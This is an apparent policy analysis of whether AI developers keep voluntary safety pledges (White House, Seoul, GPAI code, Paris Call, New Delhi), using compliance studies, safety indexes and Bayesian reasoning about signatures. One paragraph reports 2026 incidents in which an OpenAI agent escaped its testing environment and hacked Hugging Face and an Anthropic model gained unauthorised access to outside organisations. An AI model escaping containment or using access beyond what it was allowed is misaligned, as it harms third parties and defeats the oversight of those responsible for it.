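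The EPA's release figures and planned regulation backed the 33/50 programme, although it had no outside auditors. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that members cut their releases more than other firms did. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued that the fall continued a trend that had begun before the programme, so the evidence is uncertain even in this favourable case.

Hardly any evidence isolates the effect of sanctions, because these programmes rarely punished anyone. The UN Global Compact removes companies that stop reporting, but a company can satisfy that rule by writing a report. Christmann and Taylor's work suggests that demanding customers can partly substitute for sanctions, since losing a large contract hurts a company more than being removed from a list of signatories.

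All these comparisons between programmes have their own selection problem. Companies with something to hide are less likely to join a programme that sends auditors, so strict programmes may look effective partly because they deter the worst firms. This problem is smaller for Responsible Care's change after 2005, because most of the large companies were already members, though those unwilling to face auditors could still have left the association.

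### Are firms abroad any different?

The American studies do not directly show whether foreign signatories behaved better. Neither King and Lenox nor Potoski and Prakash compared foreign-owned plants with domestic ones. Berliner and Prakash studied only companies based in the United States, and they warn that their findings may not apply to members elsewhere.

The evidence from China concerns foreign pressure on local companies, and on balance it suggests that this pressure helps. Christmann and Taylor's earlier survey found that companies with foreign owners and customers tended to have better environmental practices, and Marquis and colleagues found that foreign stakeholders were associated with more honest use of reporting standards. Findings on foreign investors are mixed. In the review by Liu and colleagues, one study links foreign institutions to greater use of the Global Reporting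 Initiative's standards, while another finds that companies with foreign investors were less likely to report against the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

Unlike a Chinese supplier, a large firm that signs a pledge abroad is often the powerful customer itself, and few people in the host country can threaten its business. Monitoring matters for both. A multinational that has certified its plants in several countries faces inspectors of very different strictness, and the contrast between the American and British results for ISO 14001 suggests that the same certificate can go with different conduct in different countries. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would still work where mandatory regulation was weaker.

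## Have AI firms kept the pledges they signed?

AI firms have partly kept many of their pledges. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety frameworks they promised. But most of these frameworks leave companies so much discretion that an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had broken one, and several leading developers have since weakened theirs.

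### What sixteen companies promised the White House

The most systematic study of compliance covers a pledge that was domestic for most of its signatories. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from fifteen AI companies, such as testing models, protecting them from theft and marking AI-generated images and audio. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. It scores each company on what the company had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

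The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which they would want customers to know anyway. They scored worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run it. The average score was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its models well, because it may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, so companies can evidently disclose something.

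The average score for marking AI-generated content, 92 percent, overstates how well the companies did. Half of them do not make models that produce images or audio, and the researchers gave all of those companies full marks. The companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent, which is still the highest for any commitment.

Companies that signed early scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the researchers scored them, so Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. All six had signed in July, and the only other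 company to sign then was Inflection, which scored 37 percent, so the early signers and the Forum members are largely the same leading developers.

The study can't show whether signing changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before the pledge or for companies that never signed. It also counts only what companies chose to disclose. Just one of the eight commitments asked them to report publicly, so a company that kept the other seven in private would score badly.

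Fourteen of the sixteen companies made promises to their own government. The other two were Cohere, a Canadian company that scored 43 percent, and Stability AI, a British company that scored 37 percent. Both scores were close to or below the average for the September group. Four of Cohere's thirteen points came from the indicators on marking images and audio, which it does not generate. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since both companies are far smaller than Google or Microsoft and may have had fewer people to write public documentation.

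### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul commitments are a better test of foreign signatories because only two of the twenty companies, Naver and Samsung, come from a host country. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the signatories also agreed to release details of their risk thresholds before the next summit, which France held in February 2025, so anyone can check whether they did.

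Several companies had been publishing frameworks of this kind since September 2023, so the Seoul pledge required little new from them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in early February 2025, close to the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and released its final version in August. Four companies, including MiniMax and Nvidia, had very little time because the British government added them to the list of signatories on 7 February, days before the summit.

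METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, names six signatories that had published no policy by December 2025. They are 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Inflection AI from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failing to keep the commitment.

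Among the foreign signatories, nine of the eleven American companies published a framework, compared with two of the seven from elsewhere. Journalists and researchers watch the large American developers most closely, and most of the American companies had more to lose from the embarrassment of not publishing one. Some of the companies that published nothing may also not consider their models frontier models. But Mistral, one of Europe's best-known developers, has no obvious excuse for still having no published framework in June 2026, more than two years after it signed.

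### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Cohere 8 percent.

The standard was demanding, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. However, a company that copied the best wording from any of the twelve on each point would have scored 54 percent, so the field's youth does not fully explain the low scores. SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent.

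Signatories of the Seoul pledge explained how they make decisions better than they defined their risk limits. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50 percent for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. But every company scored below 25 percent for defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count. Since the Seoul text asks companies to define which risks they would consider intolerable, a framework published on time without such a definition only partly fulfills the pledge.

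The researchers read documents but did not inspect practice, so they may underrate careful companies that write little and overrate careless ones that write well. xAI's practice, for example, differed from its documents. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Its February draft had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month after the model, dropped the thresholds. This may not technically breach the Seoul commitments, because each signatory sets its own limits, but limits don't restrain a company that can drop them after its model exceeds them.

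In 2025 a group of British parliamentarians also accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March and documented only some weeks later. The signatories promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but the only deadline in Freshfields' summary is for the thresholds. Google could therefore argue that the delay fell short of good practice but did not break the text of the commitments. That defence would seem weak to anyone who wants to know about a model's dangers before using it.

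### How companies have rewritten their promises

Some companies have weakened their frameworks since first publishing them. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from xAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies that updated their frameworks during the study, and noted a later change by Anthropic.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testers examine its safeguards | It "may" give outside testers unredacted documents |
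| xAI | It notifies law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils that oversee the framework | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Defines dangerous AI research ability partly by a doubling in the pace of progress | Refers to "substantially accelerating" progress, with no number |
| Anthropic | Promises to pause if it cannot make a model safe enough, even if others do not | No promise to pause on its own |

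The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

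Companies can give reasons for these changes. A threshold written in 2023 may have turned out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. Anthropic published extensive reasoning when it removed its pause commitment in February 2026. xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly justify their changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or wanted more freedom. A company may also simplify its public text while making its internal rules stricter.

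Even so, these changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The promise has no exception for what competitors do. Google DeepMind's later framework adds a marginal-risk clause, a type of clause that the AI Office has told signatories of the GPAI code to use only in exceptional circumstances. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model 5 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available. If they take turns releasing models at that limit, the risk they accept will double after fifteen releases without either company breaking its own rule.

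The law may lead companies to publish fuller frameworks but promise less in them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will". But the Future of Life Institute found that five American companies, including Meta and xAI, published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits.

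### Testing by governments before release

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the first in the series that continued in Seoul, leading developers and several governments reached an understanding that governments would test powerful new models before release. The understanding had little detail, and companies acted on it slowly. In April 2024, press reports said that several large developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute early access to their models. A month later, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that a number of companies had agreed to let the institute test models before deployment.

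Some firms have kept them. In late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the sixteen White House signatories, Wang and colleagues credited only these two with sharing non-public information with a government, because both had signed agreements that gave the American institute direct access to their models. The two companies gave the British institute the access it wanted at about the time they made a similar arrangement in the United States, so it is hard to credit Bletchley alone.

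Britain still needs the companies' consent to access their models, because it has no AI law that could require them to grant it. The EU no longer has to rely on consent. Under a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, the European Commission can specify the technical means a developer must use to give evaluators access to its model, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

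### The GPAI code under enforcement

Compliance with the GPAI code is harder to judge because signatories send much of the required paperwork to the AI Office and do not have to publish it. The European Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it. Officials held regular talks with them for a year before fines became possible, and the Commission still prefers talks to using its formal powers.

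Public evidence is patchy. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which covers Californian and European law. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of incidents, although signatories of the code's safety chapter promise to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. A company can report incidents without a written rule, but a rule would make it more likely to report embarrassing ones.

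The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The EU had postponed other parts of the Act, including most rules for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

The European Commission asked some of the most advanced AI developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests to Euractiv in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

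The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained their models on, and many had published a thin summary or none. Only 21 companies have signed the code's copyright chapter, so at least ten of those asked had not. The Commission did not name the companies it asked, so the requests do not show whether signatories had done better than the others.

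Two signatories came under particular pressure after incidents in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for these providers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office sent the two companies information requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

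Those requests don't establish that either company broke the code, and legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. OpenAI had notified the EU about the Hugging Face hack, according to Euractiv. Signing the whole code may have made both companies' dealings with the AI Office smoother, but they had not satisfied the regulator voluntarily and still faced formal scrutiny.

The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These reports could alert officials to problems that a company's own paperwork would leave out. None of the environmental programmes described earlier relied on a similar channel.

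### Signatories and non-signatories compared

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best available comparison of companies that signed with companies that did not. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3, an A+. The table shows each company's score beside its record on two pledges and, where available, the score Stelling and colleagues gave its framework.

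| Developer | Seoul commitments | Framework published | GPAI code | Framework score | Overall safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Signed | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | Signed | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | Refused | 21% | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Signed | No | Not signed | None | 0.88 |
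| Alibaba | Not signed | No | Not signed | None | 0.87 |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | Safety chapter only | 16% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | Not signed | None | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed | No | Signed | None | 0.33 |

The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45, and the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 0.67. Most of the difference comes from the top three signatories. The other four average 0.80.

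Companies also get some credit in the scores just for signing, because the institute counts signing the Seoul commitments and the GPAI code among its 37 indicators. They could supply extra evidence by answering a survey, and the five that did so scored highest. Those five may be safer, or just more willing to talk. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, though it does not grade the companies itself.

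Mistral is the clearest case of a firm whose practice did not match its pledges. It signed both, one of them in its home bloc, and finished last. The experts criticised its lack of a framework, its weak results on safety tests and its leaders' habit of playing down the risks of advanced AI. xAI signed in Seoul and accepted the code's safety chapter, but the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. It fell from fourth place to seventh in about six months.

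Alibaba signed neither pledge but scored about the same as Zhipu, and the experts credited it with disclosing more than other Chinese developers about how its models misbehave. Neither company has published a safety framework, though Zhipu had promised one.

Meta refused the GPAI code and still rose from sixth place to fourth. In its latest framework, it promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down. Signatories of the code's safety chapter promise the AI Office something similar but do not have to make it public. Neither Meta nor Google, which signed the whole code, had published a detailed specification when the institute collected its evidence, but anyone will be able to check whether Meta keeps its promise.

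## How much does a signature tell us about a firm's safety practice?

For most AI pledges, a signature alone should barely change an outsider's opinion of a firm's safety practice. It is good evidence of safe practice only when careful firms are much more likely to sign than careless ones, and many pledges are easy for both to sign.

### Updating on a signature

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this. It is simplest in odds. An outsider who thinks a firm has a 40 percent chance of having good safety practice gives it odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. When the firm signs a pledge,

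new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of good firms that sign divided by the share of poor firms that sign. If the firm refuses, the outsider uses the shares that refuse. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability.

Suppose 40 percent of firms have good safety practice, and that 80 percent of good firms sign a pledge while 30 percent of poor ones do. Of 100 firms, 40 are good and 32 of those sign, while 60 are poor and 18 of those sign. So 32 of the 50 signatories are good, and a signature raises the probability that a firm is good from 40 to 64 percent. This is equivalent to multiplying the odds by 80/30, or about 2.67.

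The table repeats this calculation for three kinds of pledge. All the inputs are invented, including the 40 percent starting point, because nobody has measured these shares.

| Kind of pledge | Good firms that sign | Poor firms that sign | Chance that a signatory is good | Chance that a refuser is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-universal | 95% | 90% | 41% | 25% |
| Costly and checked | 80% | 30% | 64% | 16% |
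| Defensive (appeals most to firms that fear regulation) | 60% | 80% | 33% | 57% |

Signing the near-universal pledge raises the estimated chance that a firm has good safety practice by about one percentage point. Refusing to sign lowers it by much more, because only eight firms in 100 refuse and six of those eight have poor practice. Signing the defensive pledge also lowers the estimate.

Small changes to the inputs can change these estimates a lot. If 90 percent of good firms and 95 percent of poor ones signed the near-universal pledge, a signatory's chance of being good would fall from 41 to 39 percent, but a refuser's would rise from 25 to 57 percent. Outsiders will never know the shares that precisely, so they shouldn't read much into a lone refusal without other evidence.

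How much we can learn from a signature on the checked pledge depends on how strict the checks are. If officials stopped checking and 70 percent of poor firms signed, a signatory's chance of being good would be 43 percent. If stricter checks kept all but 10 percent of poor firms from signing, it would be 84 percent. The result also depends on the initial estimate. Someone who thought a firm had a 20 percent chance of being good would raise that to 40 percent after seeing it sign the original checked pledge, and someone who started at 70 percent would raise it to 86 percent.

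Signing many weak pledges doesn't tell us much more about a firm's safety practice either. If a firm decided on each pledge independently, signing five near-universal ones would raise the probability that its safety practice is good from 40 percent to 47 percent. Firms usually sign the next pledge for the same reasons as the last, so the true gain is smaller. This is a reason not to be too impressed that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have backed all five foreign AI pledges.

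### What each motive implies

Motives affect what a signature tells us about safety practice only by influencing which firms sign. Pre-emption, or signing to head off a law, best fits the defensive pledge. A strict law would cost the most to firms with the weakest safety practices, so they gain the most from avoiding one. But keeping a serious promise would also cost them the most, so pre-emption should attract them mainly where nobody checks compliance.

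Careful and careless firms both want a good reputation. If signing is easy and nobody checks compliance, nearly every firm is likely to sign, so a signature tells us little about safety practice. The result can be worse, as with the American investors who signed the Principles for Responsible Investment and ignored them. A signature is good evidence of safe practice only where careless firms expect someone to expose them.

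A signature is harder to interpret when a firm signs to shape regulation. If the firm wants to defend its unusual practices to officials, those practices may be better than the standard ones or an excuse for doing less. An outsider who doesn't know which should treat the signature as little evidence either way about the firm's safety practice.

Market access also attracts firms with both good and poor safety practices, so how much a signature tells us depends on what the host requires. Safe Harbor required little in practice, so its certificates showed little. In New Delhi, the host attached no entry conditions, but the companies had plenty of business in India. Nolan reports that India had become Anthropic's second-largest market and that Microsoft had already committed $17.5 billion to the country. Both companies had good reason to please the Indian government, whatever their safety practices.

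### Present practice and future practice

The calculation so far covers only what a firm already does. A pledge can also change what the firm does later, which matters more to a customer choosing a supplier for the next three years.

Suppose 40 of 100 firms have good safety practice, and 80 percent of both the good and the poor firms sign a pledge purely for market access. Because both groups are equally likely to sign, a signatory's chance of being good is still 40 percent. If enforcement then makes half of the 48 poor signatories improve, those 24 firms and the 32 that were already good make up 56 of the 80 signatories, or 70 percent. Their customers are as well protected as if the firms had signed out of concern for safety.

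Motive therefore matters less once someone enforces a pledge. But a signature predicts good practice only if enforcement depends on it. If a law binds the firms that refused just as strictly, half of the 12 poor refusers will improve too, and 14 of the 20 refusers, again 70 percent, will have good practice. The EU's AI Act comes close to this, since it also binds companies that refused the GPAI code.

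Without enforcement, a firm's motive matters more, because only its own reasons sustain the practice. Firms' safety practices can also get worse, as they did when several AI developers weakened their safety frameworks. If a quarter of the good firms that signed the near-universal pledge later let their standards slip, a signatory's chance of being good would fall from 41 to 31 percent.

### A rough count of real developers

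The Future of Life Institute's grades for nine AI developers allow a crude estimate with real firms. The count below treats the three that scored above 2 out of 4.3 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) as good and the other six as poor. The last column leaves out the three Chinese firms because Chinese developers rarely sign foreign pledges, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

| Pledge | Good developers that signed | Poor developers that signed | Likelihood ratio | Ratio without Chinese firms |
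|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 3 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| GPAI code, safety chapter | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Paris Call | 2 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 4 | 2 |

Of the pledges compared, the Paris Call has the strongest link to high grades from the institute, which is surprising for such a hedged text. The institute stopped collecting evidence five months before the Call existed, so signing cannot have raised anyone's grade. The companies that signed already tended to have higher grades.

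Nine firms are far too few to rely on, though. If Meta signed the Call tomorrow, the Call's ratio would fall from 4 to 2. The line between good and poor grades is arbitrary, and the grades give a little credit for signing in Seoul and for signing the GPAI code. The count also doesn't show why the developers with poor grades stayed away from Paris. If the reason was slow paperwork or American politics, the pattern may not hold for the next firm that signs. Anyone who has the grades doesn't need the signatures to judge a firm's safety practice.

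### Five questions for a reader

Most readers will never have the numbers to calculate how strongly a signature indicates safe practice, but they can look for features of the pledge that make careless firms less likely to sign or more likely to improve.

1. Could the firm have complied without changing anything? It is worth asking this about an imaginary careless firm too. If a careful firm can keep the promise for nothing and a careless one can't, the signature is informative. If both can, it isn't.
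2. Can outsiders check? If they can't, a careless firm can sign and do nothing.
3. What follows a breach? A penalty discourages empty signatures and gives signatories a reason to improve.
4. Who refused, and which parts? A list with no refusals can't separate firms, and a firm that signs some chapters shows which promises it found hard.
5. Did the firm stay when it became costly? Staying under pressure is new evidence, often better than the original signature.

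A signature almost certainly tells us less about a firm's safety practice if the firm wrote the pledge. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the White House accord to President Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. If so, Meta could have left out anything it could not promise, and its signature is weaker evidence than those of the other companies.

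The table answers the questions for two pledges with no law behind them and one with a law.

| Question | Paris Call | New Delhi commitments | GPAI code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a careless firm comply without changing? | Mostly | Mostly | No, if it builds the most advanced models |
| Can outsiders check? | In part, if signatories publish what they promised | Usage reports yes, testing in part | The AI Office can, the public mostly can't |
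| What follows a breach? | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Formal action under the AI Act |
| Who refused? | Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI are absent without explanation | No known public refusal | Meta refused, xAI accepted this chapter only |
| Did firms stay when it became costly? | Not yet tested | Not yet tested | Yes, in the first weeks of enforcement |

### The Paris Call

In the text that the Government of the Netherlands published, developers promise ways to shut down model operations "within their control", and the examples include restrictions, pauses and shutdowns. A company that runs its model on its own servers can already do all of these. The promise covers little of what happens to an open-weight model after release, because the company doesn't control copies that other people have downloaded. Developers commit only to "working on" a clear internal governance structure with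 independent oversight.

Some of the other promises would be harder for a careless firm. Signatories agreed to create a public repository, which could hold their test methods and stress test results. If they build it, outsiders will be able to compare companies and see which have contributed nothing. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, who could report a gap between a company's publications and its practice. Neither promise has a deadline. The signatories also agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for serious incidents would help, but that promise is too vague to break.

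SaferAI, which helped score companies' safety frameworks, signed the Call as a civil society organization. It could use the same methods to check these promises, but it cannot require companies to hand over documents.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing a pledge of this kind, describing what they did about each commitment and especially what they changed because of it. The Paris signatories would have to publish theirs by 9 May 2027. A firm that published such a report without being asked would give outsiders much better evidence of its safety practice than its signature did.

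For now, the Call is closest to the near-universal pledge in how little it requires, though few developers have signed it. Its ratio in the rough count was 2 to 4, but it is still open for signature, and the ratio will probably fall if more companies join because nothing in the text would deter a careless firm from signing.

### The New Delhi commitments

The New Delhi commitments are weaker evidence about safety because they hardly cover it. The usage commitment was easy for companies that already published usage studies. The language commitment sounds more demanding, but IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that it preserves "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies". A company could add one small test in one neglected language and claim to have complied.

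Outsiders can partly check a firm's results, even if they can't check its effort. Anyone who speaks Hindi or Yoruba can ask a public model questions and judge the answers without the company's permission.

The language commitment also matters for safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) explains that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) and advanced cyber risks are mostly in English, and that a model that behaves safely in English may not do so in other languages. Testing whether a model would help build a weapon when asked in Swahili would be useful, but the New Delhi text doesn't require it. Signing is therefore almost no evidence of whether a company does such tests, and the ratio is probably very close to one.

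### The safety chapter of the GPAI code

This chapter (Samwald et al.) is the most demanding of the three. It requires a company to assess its models against a written framework. It also requires outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. A careless developer of advanced models could not do all this without changing its practice.

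The chapter has little effect on other companies. The European Commission also lists smaller companies such as Pleias and LINAGORA as full signatories, but their signatures are not evidence that they could handle dangerous models.

Outsiders, mostly officials, can check more than they could under either of the other pledges. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It could not examine every new model closely, so a careless company might reasonably hope to escape notice for a while.

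*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers. These powers come from the Act, so Meta is subject to them even though it did not sign. They are a good reason to expect better practice from any developer selling in Europe, whether or not it signed.

Signing also carried less risk in 2025 than it does now. The European Commission promised companies at the time that it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A careless firm could have signed then, hoping to catch up or withdraw before the fines began in August 2026. Firms that have remained signatories since then have given somewhat better evidence of their safety practice than they did by signing.

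More evidence will come when officials update the code and invite signatories to sign again. If the new version is stricter, signing it will be stronger evidence of a firm's safety practice than staying on the old list.

A likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 3 seems reasonable for a developer of advanced models, in line with the rough count. That would raise an outsider's estimate from 40 percent to between 50 and 67 percent. It leaves plenty of room for exceptions such as xAI, which accepted this chapter and then scored badly on safety.

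### Vague pledges and later laws

Defenders of vague pledges argue that even a weak promise can establish a norm that later becomes law. The Carnegie Endowment describes voluntary commitments as a basis for building consensus, but not a replacement for regulation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that the New Delhi commitments were a good sign and might begin "a process leading to binding international agreements".

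There is some evidence that voluntary pledges shape later rules and practice. The GPAI code's safety chapter builds on the Seoul promises, and Georgetown University's CSET thinks the chapter may shape what the world expects of frontier developers. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make its own accord binding. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* credits years of research and advocacy for the New Delhi language commitment and calls it a massive step forward. Five months after the New Delhi summit, the Frontier Model Forum cited that commitment in its brief on testing for dangerous capabilities, though its members may have been planning the work already.

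The argument that voluntary pledges can harden into law may well be right, but it doesn't help a reader judge one firm. A norm is strongest when nearly every firm has signed, and a signature then does the least to distinguish one firm from another. If the norm becomes law, it will also bind the firms that never signed. That outcome isn't guaranteed, since experiments suggest that voluntary promises can reduce support for regulation. A government could reasonably welcome a vague pledge even if its citizens can't learn anything from it about a particular signatory.

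### When a refusal is candid

A firm may also refuse to sign because it takes promises seriously. Its lawyers may object to wording that a careless rival would sign without reading, or its engineers may know that they can't meet a deadline. Meta refused to sign the GPAI code and still earned a better safety grade than Mistral, which signed it. Microsoft attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign the accord, according to Stan, and then signed in Paris six weeks later. Its earlier decision not to sign doesn't look like carelessness.

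A refusal is an unreliable sign of poor safety practice because good firms may be likelier to refuse than poor ones. Under the near-universal pledge, a firm that refused had a 25 percent chance of being good when poor firms were slightly likelier to refuse, and a 57 percent chance when good firms were.

Direct evidence of a firm's practice can outweigh its decision to sign or refuse a pledge. Suppose a firm refuses the near-universal pledge, which lowers its chance of being good to 25 percent, and then publishes detailed results of tests for dangerous capabilities. If good firms are four times as likely as poor ones to publish such results, its chance rises to 57 percent, above the 41 percent for a firm that only signed. A firm that signed the checked pledge starts at 64 percent, but its chance falls to 31 percent if it releases a model without the test results it promised and poor firms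 are four times as likely as good ones to do that.

Candour should count in a firm's favour only when the firm has published something outsiders can read. Meta has stated its objections and published a safety framework. Google has not explained its absence from the Paris Call, so outsiders should not assume that it was being either careful or careless.
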